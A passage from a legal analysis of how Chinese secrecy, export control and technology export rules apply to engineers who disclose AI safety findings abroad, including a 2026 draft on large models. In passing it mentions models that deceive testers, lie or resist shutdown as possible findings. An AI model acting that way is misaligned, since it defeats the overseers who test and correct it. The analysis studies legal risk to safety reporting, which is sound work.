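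Where an organisation's breaches lead to leaks of state secrets, Article 67 of the same regulation provides for criminal liability. It also requires the secrecy administration to make sure that the department in charge deals with any responsible person who is outside the system of disciplinary sanctions. Article 73 has neither provision, and the regulation specifies no penalty for an employee of an ordinary private company who leaks a work secret.

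The penalty articles of the State Secrets Law don't mention work secrets. An official might try to use the catch-all at the end of Article 57's list, which covers "other" violations of the law and lets the secrecy administration press an employer to deal with someone who can't receive a disciplinary sanction. But the official would first have to show that the employee had violated Article 64, which is difficult because that article imposes its duty on organisations. The argument is slightly stronger against staff of a company that handles state secrets, but there is no known case of its use against someone who reported an AI danger.

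Sending the same material abroad is much more dangerous. In leak cases, the secrecy administration can appraise whether material is "intelligence" (情报) as well as whether it is a state secret, and the Criminal Law punishes people who illegally supply intelligence to foreign parties. An official might be demoted if a regulator's unclassified letter leaked inside China, but an engineer who emailed the letter to a foreign journalist could be prosecuted.

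## The Export Control Law of 2020

An engineer can break the Export Control Law by sharing a document that nobody has classified. Liability depends on what the information can be used for and who receives it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December. Its 49 articles deal mainly with companies that sell sensitive goods abroad.

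The law can apply when information leaves mainland China or reaches a foreigner, who may well work in the same office. It places no restriction on reporting a safety concern to a Chinese manager or regulator.

### What counts as an export

Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers "controlled items", which include dual-use, military and nuclear items and any other goods, technologies and services that relate to national security and interests or to international duties such as non-proliferation. Technical documents and other data about an item are also controlled items.

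The article covers the transfer of controlled items out of China, and also their provision by Chinese citizens or organisations to foreign organisations or individuals. The wording does not limit where that provision takes place. An engineer in Hangzhou who hands a controlled file to a German colleague at the next desk has provided it to a foreigner, much as under the "deemed export" rule in US law. The wording also seems to cover a Chinese citizen who has moved to Singapore and gives the file to a local journalist. A developer with foreign staff therefore has to consider who receives an internal safety memo, but only if the memo contains a controlled item.

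The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2024) provides the details. It took effect on 1 December 2024 and replaced four older regulations on nuclear, missile, biological and chemical items. Its translator notes that the Chinese term for "outside China" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. An email from Shenzhen to a Hong Kong university is therefore a transfer out of China, even though the university is not foreign under Chinese law.

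Under the regulation, exports also include transfers through donation, exhibition, cooperation, assistance "and other means". Because gifts count, the narrow reading that might protect an unpaid email under the technology export rules does not apply to dual-use items. Posting a controlled file on a public website probably counts as well, since it resembles an exhibition and the wording is open-ended.

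Services can be exports too. The official control list, MOFCOM's *中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单*, defines technology to include technical support, such as training, consultancy and the teaching of knowledge and skills. If the technology is controlled, an engineer who explains over the phone how to reproduce a dangerous result might be exporting it, even without sending any documents.

A MOFCOM notice of June 2026 shows more fully how the ministry understands such transfers. It lists exchanges, gifts, testing, joint research, employment arrangements and consultancy as routes by which controlled technology may unlawfully leave the country, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. The notice covers only strategic minerals, but none of these routes is specific to minerals.

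### The published lists

Article 9 requires the authorities to publish the control list promptly. An AI engineer can read it, which is an advantage over the secrecy lists. The current list combines the annexes of the older regulations with more than ten separate announcements. It has ten industry categories, each divided into equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software and technology.

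No entry covers AI models, their trained parameters or the methods for training them, and the yearly update did not add one. MOFCOM and the customs administration issued the 2026 licence catalogue (*商务部 海关总署公布2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》*, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* compares it with the 2025 edition and finds dozens of additions, including tungsten alloys, samarium, indium compounds, drug precursors and the technology for producing some of the new materials. The separate technology export catalogue under the Foreign Trade Law does name some AI technologies.

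Safety evaluators, however, test models for dangerous abilities, some of which involve items on the dual-use list. The evidence from a test can therefore be controlled even though the model is not.

| What a test might show | Nearest entries | How well the evidence fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps to grow or alter a listed pathogen | 1C351, 1C353, 1E301 | Well, if the record contains working instructions |
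| The model helps to make a listed precursor chemical | 1C350, 1E302 | Well, on the same condition |
| The model helps to design a nuclear detonator | 3A232, 3E201 | Well, on the same condition |
| The model breaks an encryption product | 5A004, 5D002, 5E002 | Possibly, if the method or code serves listed code-breaking equipment |
| The model writes malware or finds flaws in ordinary software | None | Poorly |
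| The model deceives its testers or resists shutdown | None | Not at all |

The biology entries fit best. Entry 1E301 covers technology for developing, producing or using the listed pathogens, toxins and genetic material, and it sets no performance threshold. The listed pathogens include Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and SARS-CoV-2. A transcript in which a model explains how to culture one of them could contain such technology.

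The match is looser for encryption. Entry 5A004 covers equipment that cracks, weakens or bypasses cryptography, and the related software and technology entries cover only items "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using such equipment. A general-purpose model that happens to find a weakness was not designed for that purpose, but an official could still argue that code for a working attack was specially designed for it.

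This list mostly doesn't cover details of the firm's computing power. Entry 4A003 controls computers above 8 weighted teraflops (a measure of calculating speed), a low threshold by the standards of AI development. But the category has no entry for technology related to such computers, so a description of the cluster that trained a model is not a listed item.

The list defines technology as the specialised information and knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a product. Accurate instructions for growing a listed virus might meet that definition, but a sentence saying that a model gave such instructions doesn't tell the reader how to grow it. Leaving the instructions out would usually keep a disclosure outside the list's scope, and a careful biosecurity researcher would leave them out anyway.

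### Public information and basic research

The exclusions for public information and basic research are in the notes to the control list, not in the Export Control Law itself. Under these notes, technology controls do not apply to information in the public domain, technology in basic scientific research, or knowledge needed for an ordinary patent application. The notes also exempt software that is in the public domain or sold at retail without restriction.

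"Public domain" means technology or software that is already in open use and whose further spread is free of restrictions other than copyright. The exclusion should cover a transcript in which a model merely repeats a published laboratory protocol, but probably not one in which it fills a gap in the published literature, so the most alarming results are the least likely to be covered. Because the technology must already be in open use, an engineer who posts an unpublished controlled method online can't rely on the post itself having made it public.

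The definition of basic research is also narrow. It covers experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has essentially no specific practical purpose. A university study of why neural networks learn to deceive might qualify, but a company's test to decide whether to release a product has an obvious practical purpose.

These exclusions may not apply outside the list. Their general wording suggests that public information is exempt from all dual-use technology controls. But they appear as explanations of the list, so an official could say that they do not limit controls on unlisted items. The wording seems to favour the exporter, though nobody is known to have tested this with AI research.

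### Temporary controls and the catch-all

Under Article 9, MOFCOM can announce a temporary control on an unlisted item for up to two years, with the approval of the State Council or of the State Council and the Central Military Commission. The 2024 regulation allows two extensions, so a temporary control could last six years. No such announcement about AI models is publicly known. If MOFCOM did control a class of models this way, data related to those models would also become controlled items under Article 2, very likely including detailed safety test reports.

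The catch-all in Article 12 applies without any announcement. An exporter must apply for a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the item may endanger national security or interests, be used to make or use weapons of mass destruction, or be used for terrorism. The first risk is by far the broadest, and the word "may" sets a low bar.

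An evaluator's own report can prove what they knew. If a tester writes that a set of prompts makes a model plan attacks on power grids, and then sends the prompts to a foreign researcher, the tester can hardly claim not to have known that the prompts were dangerous. It is debatable whether prompts are "technology", but the recipient can learn from them how to use a product in a particular way, and the catch-all covers technology of any kind.

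A plain warning that a model is unsafe carries much less legal risk, because Article 12 applies to goods, technologies and services, and such a warning is none of these on an ordinary reading. An official might invoke China's reputation here too, but that would confuse the harm from news with the risk posed by an exported item. Aggregate test results fall in between. A failure rate gives an attacker little help, though a ranking of the most effective attacks gives more.

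MOFCOM has given companies some guidance on unlisted goods. Its March 2025 guide to licence applications has 66 questions and answers, according to *中国両用品目輸出許可申請表作成ガイドラインの公表等について* (2025), a notice from the Japanese export control centre CISTEC. Many of the answers concern minerals. Under the guide, products containing controlled minerals count as dual-use in circumstances such as a danger to national security. There is no known example of the catch-all being applied to AI test results.

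An exporter who is unsure whether an item is controlled can ask MOFCOM, which must reply promptly. The regulation requires the exporter to describe the item's performance and main uses and explain why they are unsure. The answer isn't a licence, but companies can use it as an important reference, according to *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026), a review of the previous year by the Chinese law firm Han Kun. A developer that wants to share safety results with a foreign institute could sensibly use this procedure. An employee who asked alone would reveal the finding and the plan to send it abroad.

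MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on a licence application, not counting time for expert opinions or site checks, and it requires documents on the end user and the intended use. If it refuses, the applicant can ask for an administrative review, whose outcome is final.

### Whether an employee can be an exporter

Most of the law's duties fall on the "exporter", which neither the law nor the regulation defines. The Chinese term is 出口经营者, which Covington translates as "export operator" in the bilingual text of the National People's Congress' *PRC Export Control Law* (2020). The word 经营者 normally means someone who runs a business.

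Much of the law makes sense only for a business. Exporters can join chambers of commerce and set up internal compliance systems, and a licence application must identify the applicant's legal representative and main manager. The authorities can suspend an exporter's operations, and Article 39 distinguishes the exporter from the "directly responsible" people who work for it. An engineer who leaks a test result against the employer's wishes and for no money is not an export business in any ordinary sense.

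Other provisions weigh against that reading. Article 2 expressly covers provision by citizens. The regulation lets MOFCOM call in or warn "organizations or individuals" who pose a risk of illegal exports. Its Article 49 refers to organisations and individuals outside China who pass on certain Chinese items as "operators", so the drafters evidently did not think only companies could be operators.

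The law's administrative fines are probably a poor fit for an individual leaker, and its criminal clause a better one. Article 43 provides for criminal liability "in accordance with the law" for whoever exports a prohibited item, or exports a controlled item without a licence. It does not use the word "exporter". Prosecutors would still need a matching offence in the Criminal Law, and smuggling, the usual offence for goods, does not easily cover an email. If an engineer sent controlled biological instructions abroad, state security officers would probably look first at the offences for supplying secrets or intelligence to foreigners.

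### Information about export controls

Article 32 adds a restriction that is separate from the controls on items. In the National People's Congress' English text, any organisation or individual in China must follow the relevant laws when giving "export control-related information" to parties overseas, and may not give it if doing so might endanger national security or interests. This applies to people who are not exporters and to foreigners who live in China.

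The law doesn't define this information. The most likely target is cooperation with foreign enforcement, such as a Chinese company telling a US official where a shipment of chips went. A finding that a model resists shutdown is not information about export controls. But safety disclosures often mention how a developer trained its model, and an engineer might tell a foreign official that the developer used chips the United States bars companies from selling to China. Nothing in Article 32 limits it to China's own export controls, so this part of the disclosure could breach it.

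Article 38 of the regulation requires Chinese citizens and organisations to tell MOFCOM immediately if a foreign government asks for a visit, an inspection or "other matters" related to export controls, and they may not agree without the ministry's consent. The fine for agreeing without it is up to RMB 500,000, or RMB 500,000 to 3 million in serious cases. A foreign AI safety institute's questions about a model's behaviour should fall outside the rule, but its questions about the chips might not if the institute is part of a government. Foreign journalists and private researchers are not governments, so only Article 32 applies to conversations with them.

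Breaching Article 32 carries no fine of its own. Article 43 instead refers to other laws where a violation endangers national security or interests.

### Penalties, at home and abroad

An exporter who exports a controlled item without a licence faces a fine of five to ten times the illegal turnover. If the turnover is below RMB 500,000, or there is none, the fine is RMB 500,000 to 5 million. On a literal reading, an engineer whom MOFCOM treated as an exporter would face a fine of at least RMB 500,000 for a single email sent without payment. The authorities may also refuse the exporter's licence applications for five years and ban the responsible individuals from the relevant export work for five years, or for life after a criminal conviction.

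Colleagues may be easier to punish than the person who sends the file. Article 41 of the regulation covers anyone who incites or helps an exporter, importer or end user to evade the rules, even if the helper is not engaged in business activity. The fine is RMB 100,000 to 500,000 if there is little or no gain. The regulation also makes splitting an item into parts to avoid a licence a separate violation, which an official might apply to someone who sends a controlled method in several harmless-looking messages.

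Article 44 extends liability to organisations and individuals outside China whose violations endanger its national security and interests or obstruct its non-proliferation duties. Under Article 49 of the regulation, MOFCOM may require people abroad to follow the rules when they pass on certain dual-use items from China, or products made abroad with certain Chinese technologies. These provisions could cover a foreign researcher who forwards an engineer's controlled file. In practice, the threat depends on whether the researcher has business, family or travel plans in China. The threat is more serious for a Chinese engineer who has emigrated but still has relatives there or hopes to return.

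### How officials have used the law

Enforcement has grown quickly, though almost all publicly known activity concerns physical goods. Han Kun searched a commercial legal database for penalty decisions that mention dual-use items and found 14 from 2020, 99 from 2024 and 238 from 2025. A keyword search gives only a rough count, but the rise is too large to come from irrelevant matches alone. Han Kun lists the typical violations as exporting without a licence, making false declarations and failing to recognise that an item was controlled.

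Its two detailed cases involve metals. Tianjin customs fined a company RMB 500,000 for trying to export 20,440 kilograms of bismuth, worth about RMB 1.6 million, without a licence. The company had cooperated and withdrawn the shipment. In Shanghai, a trading company declared 6,613 kilograms of "magnets", worth about RMB 1.42 million, which turned out to contain controlled samarium. The company later obtained a licence for the same type of goods, but customs still fined it RMB 425,000.

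If the value of the goods counts as turnover, five times that value would have been about RMB 8 million for one company and RMB 7 million for the other. The actual fines were a small fraction of those sums, so officials can evidently be lenient. Neither company seems to have escaped liability by putting things right later, which is discouraging for an employee who hopes to explain a disclosure afterwards.

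In May 2025 the export control authorities, police and customs began a joint campaign against the smuggling of strategic minerals such as rare earths, tungsten and antimony. Han Kun's account mentions AI mainly as a use for those minerals. In October 2025 MOFCOM announced rules that would have required case-by-case review of rare earth exports for AI with potential military uses, but it then suspended them until 10 November 2026. The account describes no case about AI software, test results or an employee's disclosure.

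MOFCOM has also used the control list of foreign importers and end users, which is separate from the list of items. It made its first entries in January 2025, naming 28 US entities. In June 2026 it added ten more, including drone makers and two rare earth companies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The ban covers dual-use items of Chinese origin and also applies to people in other countries who might pass them on.

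A safety researcher is unlikely to write to a drone maker but might well send a finding to a university, regarding it as neutral. CMS reports that the 14 EU entities MOFCOM listed in July 2026 include universities and research institutions. Sending a listed university something that is not a dual-use item does not breach the ban. If the file is a dual-use item, the exporter faces a fine of 10 to 20 times the illegal turnover for trading with a listed entity, twice the usual rate.

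## The 2020 catalogue and the TikTok recommendation algorithm

China's dual-use list has no entry for AI models, but its separate technology export catalogue has covered several AI technologies since 28 August 2020, when MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a revised version. The revision added the kind of software that chooses videos for each TikTok user, while ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was negotiating to sell the app's US business.

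The catalogue gets its legal force from the Foreign Trade Law. Article 18 of the revised law gives twelve grounds for prohibiting or restricting the export of a technology, among them national security, the public interest, human health and the development of a particular domestic industry. The twelfth covers any other case in which a restriction is necessary. Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, a commentary on the revision, notes that this ground is new and doesn't depend on any other statute or treaty.

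Article 20 also allows MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily ban or restrict a technology that isn't in the catalogue. So an engineer who finds nothing relevant in the catalogue still has to check for separate announcements.

### Prohibited and restricted technologies

After the July 2025 revision, the catalogue has 23 prohibited entries and 109 restricted ones, going by the English text in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025). The prohibited entries include recipes for calligraphy ink, rare earth refining and the editing of human embryos. The AI technologies are all restricted, so a company can export them with a licence.

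The ministries' 2009 licensing measures require an exporter to get approval twice. It must first apply to its province's commerce department, before any serious talks with the foreign party. The commerce department reviews the export against China's trade policy, industrial export policy and international commitments. The province's science department has experts review national security and whether the export fits science and industrial policy. The two departments have 30 working days in total. An exporter that passes both reviews receives a letter of intent, valid for three years.

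Article 11 of the measures bars any "unit or individual" without the letter from holding substantive negotiations with foreign parties about a restricted technology or making a legally binding promise to export it.

In the second step, after the parties have signed a contract, the exporter submits it with a list of the technical documents it will send and proof of both parties' legal status. The department checks that the contract is genuine and decides within 15 working days. The contract takes effect only when the department issues the licence. If the technology is also a state secret, the exporter must pass a secrecy review before starting the licensing process.

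A developer could in principle use this procedure to share a restricted testing method with a foreign safety institute, though it would have to apply before the two sides had properly discussed what to share. Neither review covers whether the recipient could use the information to prevent harm. According to Covington, the applicant must be an entity registered in China, so an employee can't apply alone. If the licence rules apply to individual disclosures, they in effect ban employees from making them.

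### The revision of August 2020 and the sale of TikTok

The ministries had last revised the catalogue in 2008. In 2020 they removed nine entries, added 23 and changed 21 others, which brought the total from 150 to 164, according to a client note by the US law firm Steptoe. All the new entries were restricted rather than prohibited, and many concerned fields such as drones, lasers, encryption and cyber defence.

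The ministries added the AI technologies to an existing entry, information processing technology, as extra "control points", the catalogue's term for the specific content it covers. The AI technologies were therefore not among the 23 new entries. The existing entry's number, 086501X, begins with 08 because the entry dates from 2008, before the AI points were added. Steptoe counted five AI points: speech synthesis, voice recognition, automated marking of exam answers, AI user interfaces, and personalised recommendation based on data analysis.

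The last of these affected TikTok. Earlier that month the US government had ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's US operations, after a committee that screens foreign investment reviewed ByteDance's purchase of another video app, musical.ly. ByteDance was discussing a sale with several US companies. Under the revision, a sale would reportedly need Chinese approval, because the buyers would presumably want the recommendation algorithm along with the app.

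The state news agency Xinhua then published a professor's advice that ByteDance should consider suspending substantive negotiations and go through the application procedure. The advice closely follows Article 11 of the licensing measures. Steptoe also cites media reports that Chinese officials had told ByteDance, in preliminary talks, to submit any deal for approval.

The evidence is mixed on whether Beijing invented a control on recommendation algorithms in a couple of weeks to block the sale. The law firm Han Kun, writing three days after the revision, pointed out that officials had begun consulting the public on changes to the catalogue in 2018, and thought some observers were reading too much into the timing. But it also wrote that the ministries finished the revision in light of the international situation, and neither firm says whether the 2018 consultation already covered recommendation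 algorithms. Officials were able to publish a control on a commercial algorithm within weeks of the US order, but they may already have had the text ready.

The case shows that two ministries can impose a licence requirement on a deal already under negotiation, without any new law, even for a civilian product that millions of people already use. A file that an engineer is discussing with a foreign researcher could therefore become restricted between one email and the next. The Legislation Law's rule against retroactive provisions should protect emails sent before the restriction, but it wouldn't protect later ones.

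The TikTok case is much less informative about safety disclosures. The dispute over TikTok's US business lasted years, but it remained about a commercial deal in which ByteDance was selling an entire business and the buyers would have received the means to run it. No employee is publicly known to have been penalized under the catalogue for describing how the algorithm behaved.

A foreign tester who finds a fault in a Chinese AI product by using it has probably not taken part in a technology export, because using a product from abroad doesn't seem to count as receiving its technology. TikTok had been choosing videos for American users long before the revision, and Steptoe treats the sale, rather than that service, as the event that would need approval.

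### The AI entries as they now stand

The next revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. A draft of December 2022 would have left 139, but the ministries went further after receiving comments from industry. The final version, of 21 December 2023, deleted 34 entries, added four and modified 37. Han Kun expected the changes to help internet and AI companies expand abroad, and reported that the ministries had narrowed or clarified some of the draft's new entries on frontier technology in response to the comments. Companies and their staff can evidently influence the text while a draft is open for comment.

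In July 2025 the ministries added technologies for making batteries and extracting lithium, revised an entry on gallium and removed some building techniques, but they did not change the AI points.

| Addition in 2020, as Steptoe summarised it | Closest control point in the July 2025 text, as CSET translates it |
|---|---|
| Voice recognition | Point 8: "Specialized speech recognition technology for Chinese (汉语) and for ethnic minority languages" |
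| Speech synthesis | Point 15: "Specialized speech synthesis technology for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages" |
| AI user interface | Point 16: "Specialized artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages" |
| Automated marking | Point 17: "Specialized smart exam paper grading technology for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages" |
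| Personalised recommendation | Point 18: "Data analysis-based personalized information push service technology" |

Steptoe's summary mentions no language limit, so the ministries probably added the references to Chinese and minority languages in 2023. The limit makes points 8 and 15 to 17 fairly narrow. A general-purpose model that works in dozens of languages is hard to describe as technology specialised for Chinese, although a voice assistant built for Chinese speakers would fit. None of the five points mentions large language models, which is one reason the draft of October 2026 matters.

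Point 18 is not limited to particular languages. It covers learning users' preferences, sensing them in real time, modelling the features of content, matching content to preferences, and the large-scale computing that supports recommendation algorithms. All of these are based on "continuous training and optimization with massive data".

An engineer who finds that a recommendation system steers depressed teenagers towards videos about self-harm can say so without revealing any of the listed technologies. A chart showing how often this happens probably doesn't reveal any either, since a reader couldn't use it to build a recommendation system. The code that infers a user's mood from viewing habits would reveal one, because it is a method for learning preferences. An internal document that explains the weight the system gives to each signal would fall between the chart and the code, and closer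 to the code the more precise it is.

### The cybersecurity entries

Other parts of the catalogue may matter more than the AI points for staff who test general-purpose models. Entry 206404X, which the ministries added in 2020, restricts what CSET translates as "information countermeasure technology". Its control points include "vulnerability discovery and mining technology" and "malicious code compilation and injection technology". The dual-use list has no comparable entry for ordinary software flaws.

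A finding that a model can break into company networks is not itself a technology for discovering vulnerabilities. But evaluators usually get such results by connecting the model to software that lets it scan a target, try an attack and learn from the failure. That software, and possibly the prompts used with it, fits the entry well. The entry sets no performance threshold, so even a crude version could count.

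Two more entries restrict network systems, parallel processing and software for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second. The clusters that train leading models are far faster than this. A detailed account of how a developer connected the chips in a cluster and divided the work among them might count as a technology, but the number of chips does not.

The technology import and export regulation, which implements the Foreign Trade Law in this area, has no exclusions for public information or basic research like those in the dual-use list. In principle, then, an engineer can't rely on a method already having been published. But it would be odd to treat sending a foreigner something they could download as a transfer, and Article 2 refers to transferring technical secrets, which a published method no longer is.

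If a technology is in a field the catalogue covers and is also on the dual-use list, the stricter export control system applies, according to the ministries' announcement of the 2023 revision.

### Whether an unpaid disclosure is an export

Article 2 of the State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import and Export* (2020) defines a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China "by way of trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation". Its second paragraph gives examples, including the assignment or licensing of patents, the assignment of technical secrets, technical services, and "transfer of technology by other means".

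This definition doesn't affect a report to a Chinese manager or regulator, because nothing leaves the country. Telling a foreign colleague in the same Hangzhou office also seems safe under this definition, though the Export Control Law would treat it as an export if the information were controlled. Steptoe left open in 2020 whether the definition covers that kind of disclosure, but the wording clearly depends on territory.

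An engineer who emails a test method to a foreign researcher without payment is not trading or investing, but might be engaged in technical cooperation. Months of joint testing with a foreign institute could well qualify even if no money changes hands, though a single unsolicited email hardly would. "Other means" should refer to other kinds of transfer within these three channels, because the phrase appears in a list of examples of the acts that the first paragraph defines, even though it sounds broader.

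Several other features of the system support this narrow reading:

- A licence applicant must submit a contract and proof of the other party's legal status, and someone sending an unsolicited warning has neither.
- MOFCOM wrote its 2021 guidance on which acts are technology exports for enterprises, as the title of China Justice Observer's *China Issues Guidelines on Enterprises Technology Import & Export* (2021) reflects.
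- When MOFCOM wants to cover individuals, it can say so. Its 2025 announcement on rare earth technology, issued under the Export Control Law, defined exporters to include Chinese citizens and everyone in China. The technology regulation has no such definition.
- Chinese companies and universities publish papers on speech synthesis and recommendation algorithms in international journals, and no publicly known case treats such a paper as an unlicensed export.

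The best evidence for a broad reading is what a MOFCOM official told journalists in August 2020. As Han Kun quotes it, anyone transferring technology abroad must comply with the regulation, whether through trade, investment or other means. Steptoe takes this to mean that the ministry regards every kind of transfer as an export.

With TikTok for sale, the official may have meant only that a company couldn't avoid a licence by calling its deal an investment. An answer to a journalist also can't create duties that the regulation lacks. Still, a provincial official deciding what to do about a leaked file would probably give the ministry's answer a lot of weight.

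Han Kun calls the regulation's definition rough and points out another uncertainty. Practitioners usually ask whether a Chinese party is transferring technology to a foreign one, but the wording could also cover any technology that originates in China and moves abroad, whoever moves it. The second reading could apply to a foreign engineer who leaves a Chinese developer and takes a restricted method home.

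An unpaid warning without technical content is very unlikely to be a technology export. Going by the text of the rules, an unpaid transfer of restricted code to a stranger abroad probably isn't one either, but the engineer would be relying on an argument that no one is known to have tested. Ongoing technical work with a foreign organisation is the riskiest of the three, though a careful researcher might prefer to handle a serious finding that way.

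### Who can be punished, and how much

Article 11 of the Foreign Trade Law defines a "foreign trade operator" as an individual or organisation that has registered as a business, or completed other professional formalities, and trades lawfully. This definition excludes ordinary employees. 赵 (2026), writing for Global Law Office in *2025年《对外贸易法》修订要点与企业的因应措施*, criticises it for leaving the status of unregistered exporters unclear, and proposes covering anyone who actually engages in foreign trade. 赵 sees a similar problem in the Export Control Law.

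The gap protects an employee less than it seems to, because the penalty clause, Article 73, doesn't use the term. It covers the export of a prohibited technology and the unlicensed export of a restricted one, without specifying who the exporter must be. Officials must apply other laws and administrative regulations first, and can use the fines in Article 73 only where those have no relevant provision.

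Under Article 43 of the technology regulation, as revised in 2020, MOFCOM can issue a warning, confiscate illegal gains and impose a fine of one to five times those gains. An engineer who received nothing has no gains, so on a literal reading the worst administrative penalty is a warning. MOFCOM might argue that the regulation doesn't cover exports without gains and turn to Article 73, which allows a fine of up to RMB 500,000 in that case. Before the revision the maximum was RMB 50,000, according to Geopolitechs.

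Even the higher figure is low compared with the dual-use rules, which set a minimum fine of RMB 500,000 for an unlicensed export with no turnover. Anyone MOFCOM fines under the Foreign Trade Law can also challenge the decision in court.

Article 43 also refers to criminal offences, naming smuggling, illegal business operations and leaking state secrets. An unpaid disclosure doesn't look like a business operation, and smuggling is a poor fit for the same reasons as with dual-use files. Leaking state secrets would apply only if the material were a state secret, and that offence would then be a more serious problem for the engineer than a breach of the catalogue.

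For technologies outside the catalogue, an exporter that fails to register the contract receives a warning, and a fine of up to RMB 50,000 if it refuses to correct the failure. If someone discloses technology without a contract, there is nothing to register.

MOFCOM can also refuse a violator's licence applications for three years, or ban the violator from the relevant exports for one to three years. A ban would matter little to most engineers, but it would be serious for a company that sells its technology abroad, if MOFCOM held the company responsible for what an employee sent. Such a company has good reason to forbid its staff to send anything close to a catalogue entry out of the country, and to dismiss those who do, before it knows whether the law counts it as an export.

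## The October 2026 draft controls on large AI models

The technology export catalogue as revised in July 2025 does not mention large AI models, but the draft of the next revision does. In Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), dated 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The draft is not binding, but the announcement also created a duty to register some exports of the same technologies, effective on the day of publication.

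### Talks with developers before the draft

Officials had been holding closed-door talks since June 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's newsletter article *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. MOFCOM led the talks, which also involved the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not yet decided anything, and the only known proposal was an unofficial one from a roundtable of legal scholars.

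The draft is close to the lenient end of that range for models that companies publish openly, but much stricter about a few technologies related to defence and cyberattacks. A MOFCOM spokesperson said in October that the ministries had consulted research institutes and industry associations and listened to the main companies, but did not name any.

Individual employees could comment on the draft until 15 November, but not anonymously, because the announcement asked commenters for a contact person, an employer and contact details. A safety researcher could have asked for an exception for urgent warnings to foreign labs. Supporting that request with an unpublished test result would have made the comment itself a safety disclosure to a Chinese authority.

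The 2023 revision took a year to finalize, so the new entries could take a long time to become binding, and their wording may change. An employee who wants to rely on them should check whether the ministries have adopted a final version.

### The AI entries

The AI technologies concern large models, agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), computing clusters and information processing. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews, gives the thresholds from the draft's annex. The table draws on that article and the ministry's explanation.

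| Technology | Proposed status | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | The model provides a service after this training |
| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | Built specially or mainly for such uses, and as capable as the restricted agents below |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | The ministry's explanation gives none |
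| Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted | The model provides a service after this training |
| Core technologies of other large models | Restricted | Any one of: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | For example, splitting a task into 20 or more steps, running 60 or more agents together, or using 200 or more outside tools, with accuracy targets for each |
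| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | The ministry's explanation gives none |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | At least 10,000 accelerator chips, with further conditions for some technologies |

China's data security rules have a category called "important data" and a more sensitive one called "core data". An engineer who learns that management has trained a commercial model on core data has found a legal problem as well as a possible danger. But describing that data to a foreigner would be risky under secrecy law, regardless of what is in the catalogue.

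The Chinese models Kimi K3, from Moonshot, and Qwen 3.8-Max, from Alibaba, have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). 荣 also lists Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the global top ten, so it would meet the ranking condition instead.

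The entry on large models restricts their "core technologies", which most naturally means the trained parameters, the architecture and the training methods. A report that a model lies to its testers, or a table of failure rates, contains none of these. An explanation of which training step taught the model to lie might disclose a training method, if it is detailed enough for another developer to reproduce that method.

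Under the ranking condition, a model's status can change without any change to the catalogue. A model can enter the top ten when a new version performs well and leave it when foreign rivals release better models. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. So a file about an older model may be safer to share than the same kind of file about its successor, but only under the export rules.

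### What the entries mean for evaluators

Some of the agent thresholds are based on things that safety evaluators measure. One applies to agents that can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, divide the work with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of the subtasks. The spokesperson said that exporters must judge for themselves whether the interim registration duty covers their technology, and a company would presumably rely on its own test scores to do so.

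This gives some evaluation results legal significance they did not have before. If management asks an evaluator to report a weaker score so that an agent falls below the threshold, the evaluator might worry mainly about releasing an agent more dangerous than the public expects. But the altered score could also hide an unregistered export. MOFCOM has an interest in unregistered exports but no particular responsibility for whether the agent is safe.

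The entry on malicious code is more of an obstacle for evaluators. To test whether a model can write harmful software, they may build a program that lets the model write an attack, run it against a defence and rewrite it when the defence catches it. This is very close to "generation and mutation". The existing catalogue only restricts malicious-code technology, so a company can apply for a licence to export it. The draft would prohibit exporting the AI-driven version, so the developer would have no lawful way to give the program to a foreign safety institute.

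The draft would change less for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, because the existing catalogue already restricts vulnerability discovery in general. The new entry would mainly make clear that tools built around a language model are covered.

The spokesperson also said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. A model's output is arguably such a product, which would help an employee who shares a test transcript without the testing software. The argument is weakest when the transcript contains working attack code, since the recipient could learn the technique from it. The remark applied to all 40 technologies, and the ministry may have been thinking more of goods such as solar cells than of text.

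### The registration duty already in force

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a "technology export operator" (技术出口经营者) must register on MOFCOM's online platform before exporting any technology listed in the draft. The announcement names four situations:

- transferring ownership of a technology abroad, for instance by assigning intellectual property;
- licensing a technology in China for use abroad;
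- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of a technology in China;
- any other case in which MOFCOM expressly requires registration, by notice or in a similar form.

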